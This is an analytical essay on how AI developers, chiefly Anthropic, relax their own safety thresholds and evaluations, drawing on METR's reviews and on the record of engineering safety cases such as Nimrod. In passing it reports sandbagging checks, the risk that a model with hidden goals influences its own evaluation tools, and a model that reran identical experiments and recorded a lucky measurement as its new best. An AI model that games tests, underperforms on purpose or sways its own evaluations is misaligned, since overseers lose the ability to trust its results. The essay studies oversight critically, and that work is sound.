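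Anthropic had taken some steps to address the problem, although the sequence looks bad. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below the threshold, so it did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

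Thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, all the leading developers will move the line or find another way to ignore the event. Thezvi also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it is technically below it. This would be tolerable if the developers' judgement were always good, but a written threshold is supposed to help when it isn't, such as in the last days before a release.

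### Depending on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always had an exception for what other developers do, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From version 2.0, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

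This exception was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" and said Anthropic would not build or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever anyone else did. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For instance, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. The company did keep all its existing protections.

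Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, justified it mainly as a response to a collective action problem. He argued that if Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. He also argued that the strongest security levels are not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. In his view, the first policy was an early attempt at a new kind of document, so major changes were to be expected.

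Another of the reasons is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This describes well what goes wrong in a self-cleared gate, but it does not settle the remedy. The incentive exists because the company that faces the consequences of a crossing also decides whether one has happened. Anthropic made those consequences less severe, but it could also have given the decision to someone else.

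Critics replied that a commitment is worth little if the company can withdraw it once it becomes a burden, and that some people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report in which the company finds high risk but still defends the release will draw much less attention.

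Even so, they came to accept the change. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the footnote to get out of it, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because using the footnote would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't. They would have liked more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level. These suggestions are persuasive because competitors' behaviour gives Anthropic little reason to refuse them.

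Version 3.0 also introduced three commitments that depend on competitors' models and safeguards, and they are still in the policy. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying as needed. If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

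The main difference from the old footnote is which rules apply when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Before 2026, Anthropic's strict rules applied unless it could show that a rival was taking less care, whereas now the looser rules apply unless it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Two developers with this kind of policy could both be willing to do more but stay at the lower level indefinitely because neither is sure enough about the other to start.

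The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the strict rule as the default. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This last condition limits a race to the bottom, since a company that follows it can approach the least careful developer's level but never reach it. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. At all three companies, the developer that would benefit from looser rules decides whether its rivals' conduct justifies them.

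### A threshold that kept moving

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it changed that threshold four times between March 2025 and July 2026. The wording matters because AI systems that speed up the development of their successors could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

The replacement threshold in version 3.0 could mean either that AI doubles the pace of progress or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 settled on the pace of progress, which is harder to meet because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic illustrates the scale with a baseline year in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic said on its website that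 the update did not significantly change the policy, while in the log it described "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the pace of progress must be double both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its previous best pace. Tools that doubled the pace would only restore it to that previous best, which does not count. AI would have to quadruple the pace to meet the condition. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost would also qualify, by a separate route.

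Anthropic reasons that a steady trend suggests more steady progress, whereas it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose but leaves a gap if the forces holding progress back are temporary, because the pace in the example would double as soon as they disappeared. Anthropic can close the gap by anticipating that doubling, since the policy covers one that the company "observes or expects".

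The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the company's next risk report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no crossing, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. That is close enough to two that a small change in the definition could determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

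On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic had kept METR from publishing.

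This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever having to declare a crossing, since it declared one four months after the last rewrite. The announcement also gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty, because the company declared the crossing early, based on forecasts, once doing so no longer threatened a pause. The drawback is that the threshold now stops very little. Crossing it calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, and an outside review if the risk report is heavily redacted. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

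Three weeks later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a required one while it lasts, but until Anthropic formalises this one, it can end the pause without amending any policy.

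### Telling learning from erosion

It should be possible to relax a pass criterion. As thezvi argues, developers will never write a strict rule if they can never make it more lenient. The first thresholds for a new danger are also partly guesses, and some will be too low. It is hard to distinguish a developer that has learned something from one that wants to get a particular model through, but four questions help.

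The timing of the change matters most. Someone who rewrites a criterion before knowing the result can't tailor it to the result. AI developers usually have some idea of the result, because they watch their models improve during training, but a change made months before a decision is still different from one made the same week. The 2024 extension came after the missed deadline, the 2025 footnote came eight days before a release, and OpenAI published its reading together with the model. This timing doesn't prove bad faith, but it means that the case for each change depends more on the stated reason.

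A good reason for changing a pass criterion would be equally strong if the product were passing easily. Anthropic's argument about a steady pace of progress meets this standard because it follows from the threshold's purpose, but "we were late" does not. It also helps if the developer states whether the product would have passed under the old wording, which has no downside if the answer is yes.

People who need to pass a safety gate should not be the ones who change its criterion. At Anthropic, the same two officers propose amendments to the safety policy and approve the risk reports. The board votes on amendments, which provides a check, but the directors are also accountable for the company's results.

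Finally, a developer that is learning should sometimes find that its criterion was too weak. Anthropic partly passes this part of the test. It added thresholds in 2024 and early 2025, and in 2026 it gave the Trust more power over outside review. Since May 2025, however, most of its stricter rules have concerned what the company must publish and who may examine it, while the conditions for going ahead have mostly loosened. This part of the test is also the easiest to game, because a developer can offset one important concession with several easy improvements.

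To guard against one form of erosion, Anthropic already says in writing that it will try not to make its public safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This rule covers the nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but not the capability thresholds or the safeguards attached to them. Extending the rule to those thresholds and safeguards would be a small change.

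A stronger protection is to judge the current product by the old wording and apply the new wording starting with the next product. If the current product fails and the developer still wants to release it, the developer needs an exception, which leaves a visible record of the failure and covers only that product. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to state whether its security met the standard as it stood on 13 May 2025, and apply the new footnote starting with the next model.

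## Tests and surveys run by the developer

Judging a product by the old wording helps only if someone can tell whether the product meets it. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher and was therefore below the AI R&D-4 threshold. The tests Anthropic had built to decide this no longer settled the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees.

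### Tests that stop discriminating

Anthropic's tests for this threshold were rule-out tests, made up of tasks that an entry-level researcher ought to manage, so a model that failed them could not replace one. A model that passed might still be unable to, because the job also includes long, vaguely defined work that is hard to test. Once new models routinely pass a test, it is saturated and gives much the same result for a model well below the threshold as for one above it.

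According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The table shows five of the results. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level machine-learning code | Best result 190 times faster, or 427 times with an experimental scaffold | 100 times |
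| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.86 | Error of 5.3 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 66% correct | 90% |

The experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result on the first task, suggesting that better tools could reveal abilities the standard tests had missed. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross it in the near future. The two failures in the table are still somewhat informative, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought it reasonable to read the scores as close to the threshold but not quite there. However, Anthropic did not base its finding on these scores and planned to stop using most of these tests.

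### Asking sixteen colleagues

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. The company acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. It did not decide in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold.

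Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with the improvements, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It published the original split in the system card, but the table of evidence in its February *Risk Report* (2026) includes only the final result, that no participant believed the model met the threshold "as defined".

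METR saw the survey questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several features that could have nudged employees towards answering no. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened by telling employees that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", the next level of safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing a minor issue and did not object to telling employees what the survey was for.

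METR also worried that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on these five, but it received only summaries of them. Thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether Anthropic had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes, but nothing public supports that. Even if every conversation was neutral, the follow-ups were flawed because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed to danger. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but the follow-ups could only lower the number of yes answers, just as retrying only failed tests can only lower the number of failures.

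One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought the report would be more accurate if it said that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

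### A scale that starts at 50%

The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 20%, the survey would still have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". A company that released five models on results like that should expect one of them to be over the threshold, by its employees' own estimates. METR rated this a significant issue because the answers were compatible with any probability below 50%.

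The probability that justifies safeguards depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If going without necessary safeguards is ten times as bad as the burden of applying them, they are worth applying whenever the chance of needing them is above 10%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. A cut-off of 50% makes sense only if going without them is just twice as bad, which is a strange assumption for a threshold about catastrophe. Thezvi similarly argues that anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold should treat it as having crossed.

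METR proposed an easy fix. Anthropic could add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.

The number of respondents matters less. Even if Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random and all of them had said no from the start, up to 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range but would not make the respondents better judges. METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity left it sceptical that people can estimate such effects accurately. It especially doubted guesses about the upper limits of a model the respondents had barely used. The survey hints at the same problem, since participants' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between jobs must explain some of that spread, but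 I doubt they explain all of it.

### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. But it found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this", and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

METR agreed because of outside evidence. Its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any of them. Anthropic also gave METR private information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough without the outside evidence. METR rated several weaknesses in the reasoning "significant" and none "critical", but said it would probably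 have rated some "critical" if Anthropic could not have supplied more evidence and there had been no outside evidence.

Much of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR began its official review on 6 March, a month after the release, and published it in May. A few uneventful months after a release can show that it was safe, but they can't inform the decision to release. The reviewers' agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The model was almost certainly below the threshold, but the gate had not shown this when Anthropic released it.

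METR also thought the argument had a gap that no survey about replacing researchers could close. AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people kept control of the overall direction. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously and bring on the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

In Anthropic's defence, the finding made little difference to how it handled Opus 4.6. The model already had the security that crossing the threshold would have required, and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* made the required case about its risks, so the company's compliance did not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This approach was right, because when nobody can tell which side of a threshold a model is on, the safe course is to apply the safeguards required above it. Anthropic had done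 so openly in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the need for them. In February, however, the company still announced a finding, and its evidence was too weak to support it.

### When judgement replaces measurement

The same thing can happen to any developer whose products improve faster than its tests. Good tests of research ability take a long time to build because someone has to write the tasks and work out how long they would take a human expert. Anthropic's hardest tasks represented about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 beat one of them by a wide margin. A developer without hard enough tests can delay the release until it has them, assume that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask well-informed people whether they think it has. Asking people takes a few days and doesn't delay the release.

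The best-informed people work for the developer, which can weaken the gate even if they answer honestly. They know which answer would be inconvenient, and many will have helped to make the product. Their opinions are also harder to check than a test score because they rest on personal experience of working with a model, which an outsider cannot rerun like a test. Anthropic had one internal team criticise another team's findings before its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Such a review can catch careless reasoning, but everyone involved worked for Anthropic.

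Anthropic's automated biological tests for the next threshold were also largely saturated, which left more of the decision to expert opinion and trials with human participants. In one trial, experts used the model to help write a difficult laboratory protocol. Those with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, against 5.6 for those with the previous model. This suggests the newer model was slightly less dangerous, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the other group had four. Anthropic had also changed its warning level from fewer than 4.5 errors to fewer than 1.8. The change didn't affect this result, because 6.6 is above both figures, but it would have mattered if participants had averaged three errors.

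Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate the model, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic volunteered this information and warned that a model with hidden goals could influence the tools meant to measure it. The company did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. That reason is weaker if the search for such goals used any software the model had worked on.

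Ordinary mistakes seem a more likely problem than sabotage. Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It later discovered that its tests had been giving some models only a fifth of the working memory they could use. That bug could have made a model look less capable than it was, regardless of who introduced it. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and reported that its findings still held.

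A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked for this by having an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 test transcripts, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic conceded that a subtle form "could easily go undetected". Models from the same developer tend to share mistakes, so a second Claude model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

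### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. The new version of its Preparedness Framework, published the same month, relied on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, with slower, expert-led studies as a supplement.

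OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. Suppose a team has a 1 in 60 chance each day of discovering a hidden ability. Its chance of success is 5% over three days and 87% over 120 days. If automation makes the search 20 times as fast, the three-day chance rises to 64%. But automation speeds up tests that someone has already thought to write. It helps much less with finding abilities that testers stumble on while exploring, which is the purpose of a long testing period.

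thezvi points out that outside testers still had very little time in early 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days, and it seems to have done ten hours of manual testing on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not formally assess Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo would have needed more time to interpret its behaviour. By comparison, METR spent seven weeks reviewing Anthropic's argument about automated research, when the review could no longer delay a release.

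### The same finding for later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. This time Anthropic did not contact these respondents, although it suspected that doing so would lower the numbers. METR had sent the company a draft list of objections on 25 March, which may have influenced that decision. Publishing the unwelcome answers unchanged was an improvement.

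The survey also mattered less, because Anthropic had by then switched to the threshold based on the pace of AI progress. The model's gains were larger than the previous trend would predict, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI doing the research. It found that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic admitted that the basis of this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make "legible" to others, which makes it even harder to check than the survey's 16 questionnaires.

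Anthropic published examples of the model failing at research work. In one, the model was asked to make some code run faster. It reran identical code in about 160 further experiments, most of them openly labelled as a "grind", and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Staff chose the examples partly for being easy to share, so the examples show how the model fails but give little evidence of how often.

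Anthropic mostly assessed some later models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low. It likewise judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and "not close to substituting" for its researchers. This method saves effort and is sound if the finding about the stronger model was correct, but any error in that finding carries over to every model cleared by comparison. The low-risk assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 had some outside support, as Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with it.

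Anthropic followed METR's advice only in part. The Mythos Preview survey had only two more participants than the one before, and Anthropic still reported the results in terms of a 50% chance. METR had also recommended leading indicators of progress, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic was already tracking the pace of improvement in February, but called the work early-stage and had little confidence in it. By August this tracking had become central. Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, reported that Anthropic had become less sure that its research had not yet doubled in speed, because its best task-based tests were saturating. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in the February report.

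Measuring the pace of progress has problems, including the arguments about definitions that followed, but it gave METR a figure to recalculate from the private version of the August report. Nobody could have done that with the Responsible Scaling Officer's impressions.

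## Safety cases written by those who want approval

A developer that has to rely on judgement can still write down its reasoning so that others can look for weak steps. Engineers have long done this in safety cases, usually because they needed approval from a regulator or a customer. Their record is a useful guide to what happens when the gated team writes the argument for its own approval.

### From claim to defeater

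Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, with some invented details added, illustrates the parts of a safety case. Suppose the makers claim that a fault in the pump's controller, which sets the dose, will not cause an overdose. Their argument is that a separate limiter stops the motor whenever it runs for too long. Their evidence is a test in which engineers made the controller fail 2,000 times and the limiter stopped the motor every time. This gives 95% confidence that the limiter fails in fewer than about 0.15% of such faults.

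A reviewer then notices that the controller and the limiter run on the same battery. A low battery might make both fail at once, and the engineers ran all 2,000 tests on full batteries. This is a defeater, because the test results, though still correct, no longer support the claim.

The makers can repeat the tests with failing batteries or give the limiter its own power supply. If they do neither, they should record the defeater as a remaining doubt, estimate the risk, and ask someone with authority to accept it. Other defeaters concern the evidence, such as a discovery that the tested limiters came from a different factory. A defeater can also concern the claim itself, such as a report of a real overdose.

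*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews how six British industries use safety cases. Typically, independent assessors examine and challenge the argument and evidence, and a regulator can withhold permission to operate. The regulator sets a goal and the applicant must show how it has met it, so the applicant chooses both the argument and the evidence. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, wanted operators to write cases mainly to assure themselves that their systems were safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Most cases are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn which purpose a case served.

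### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave published his official findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

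Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design changes made around 1969, 1979 and 1989. He called the aircraft's safety case the best opportunity to catch these flaws, and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Three organisations worked on the case. It took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

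| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Customer and approver; wrote the last phase | Signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports |

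The safety case listed the fatal hazard, the risk of fire from the hot duct, as H73. BAE had not assessed it properly and had left it open and unclassified. The project team then had to grade the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated this one "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team leader explained that the possibility of an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable". In November 2004, four months before the case was complete, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

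He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fleet with a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fire like this would still have about a one in five chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrod had also changed during those years. Its permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the air force was flying the ageing aircraft harder by the time BAE began the safety case.

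In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The Nimrod safety case had an author, BAE, as well as an approver and an independent adviser, but the approver and the adviser relied on the impression BAE gave that the work was complete. Nurses rely on a colleague in much the same way when they hear the colleague's answer before checking a dose. BAE was also in an awkward position because it was reviewing modifications that its predecessor companies had designed.

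Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services and their regulator write safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. An independent airworthiness authority would control the whole system. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. This division of work makes sense because the people closest to the aircraft would have known about leaks and ruptured ducts, but they still needed someone else to read what they wrote and reject it if necessary.

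### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the country to adopt safety cases. She argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show.

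Engineers trying to prove that a system is safe will focus on the evidence that it is. Leveson points out in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that some such evidence always exists, even for a dangerous system. Reviewers have the same bias, and they start from an argument that someone else has arranged to look convincing.

A convincing safety case is weak evidence of safety if skilled authors could also write one for most unsafe systems. Suppose an approver thinks a system is 90% likely to be safe, and that skilled authors could write a convincing case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the probability of safety only from 90% to 91%. If hostile reviewers could reject enough bad cases that 90% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones got through, a case that survived review would raise it to 98%.

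Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias exists but think people can counter it. They argue that outsiders can find gaps in the reasoning because it is written down. Haddon-Cave, who harshly criticised the Nimrod safety case, still calls safety cases "invaluable" and wants their workings visible on the outside, like the pipes of the Pompidou Centre. Defenders also argue that authors and reviewers can search systematically for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), which gives them a reason to look for bad news.

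*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* relies more on the regulator. Peter Wilkinson worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator after Piper Alpha and later helped to design Australia's, so he was defending systems he had helped to build. He argued that both countries insist on rigorous challenge by the regulator because of confirmation bias. He also thought that Leveson gave too much weight to Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed version of the method. This objection has some merit, because confirmation bias explains only part of what happened with Nimrod. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" fits Leveson's account, but BAE also concealed unfinished work and two organisations signed reports they had not read properly.

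Wilkinson's defence works only where a regulator has enough capable people. In *NYTimes*, an engineers' email thread about an article in that newspaper, Leveson (2014) compared Norway, which had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, with the United States, which had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also described a European regulator who accepted applicants' risk calculations because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

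Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator specifies the design features or the procedures to follow. She later argued in the thread that applicants who follow a required process do not select what to show the regulator, so the bias cannot arise. Tracy White, an engineer who works with safety cases, had already objected there that people who complete a list of required tasks often cannot explain why those tasks were enough for their project. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the mailing list, knew companies that presented identical cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime.

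These replies show that prescriptive regulation is not immune to the bias, but they rest on personal experience, and nobody in the exchange had measured it. Both sides also used accident rates loosely. Leveson wrote that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson could find no source for this. Leveson also cited the excellent record of civil aviation, which uses prescriptive rules, although she had called comparisons of accident rates between countries "dicey at best".

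Wilkinson's most useful point is that detailed rules are practical only where the systems they cover are similar. Leveson admires the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an outstanding record without safety cases, but the navy runs only a few classes of similar boats. Offshore platforms differ too much for one set of detailed rules to cover them all. New AI models are more like the platforms, since even their developers' own tests go out of date within months. For such systems, a safety case written by the developer may be hard to avoid, and Leveson's objection is then a reason to organise a proper challenge to it.

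### What researchers have measured

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked real safety arguments for faulty reasoning. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately and marked every fallacy they saw, then agreed on a combined list.

| Safety case | Flaws marked by reviewer A | Flaws marked by reviewer B | Agreed list |
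|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across Europe as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A typical flaw was evidence that did not bear on the claim. In the vertical-spacing case, the authors claimed to have enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of their four supporting statements was relevant. The others established that parts of the training programme had been specified, which is no evidence that the training would work. In the air traffic case, the authors argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

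The total of 29 exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, because 15 were the same faulty step repeated. Two of the three cases were also preliminary, and the researchers judged only the reasoning, so a system whose case was badly argued could still be safe. But the flaws were in published documents that their authors had every reason to get right, and readers without specialist knowledge could find them. That supports the defenders' claim that a written case exposes its reasoning, but it also suggests that earlier readers had not taken full advantage of this.

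The two reviewers also often found different flaws, so one careful reader is not enough. In the air traffic case, reviewer A found only four of the eight flaws that reviewer B found, which suggests that A may have found about half of all the flaws. This would make the total about 20, with six that neither reviewer noticed. The true number could well be higher, because some flaws are harder to see than others.

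Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 33 fallacies. They reasonably left out wishful thinking, because nobody is likely to write it openly into a safety argument. Yet unwritten wishful thinking did much to undermine the Nimrod safety case. A reviewer who checks only the written logic could miss it, and would do better to ask which hazards the authors spent the least time on.

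Attempts to quantify the strength of a case have not solved the problem either. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Those who propose a method usually offer one example with a plausible answer, and do not test the method in an experiment or against past cases.

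Writing safety cases may not make systems safer at all. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value poor. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method in the 1990s, so they had no obvious motive to be harsh. They describe published accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They also note that the main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work.

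Wilkinson cites a more favourable 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically. This benefit is believable, but the evidence for it rests on perceptions, and major accidents are too rare to show whether the rules prevented any.

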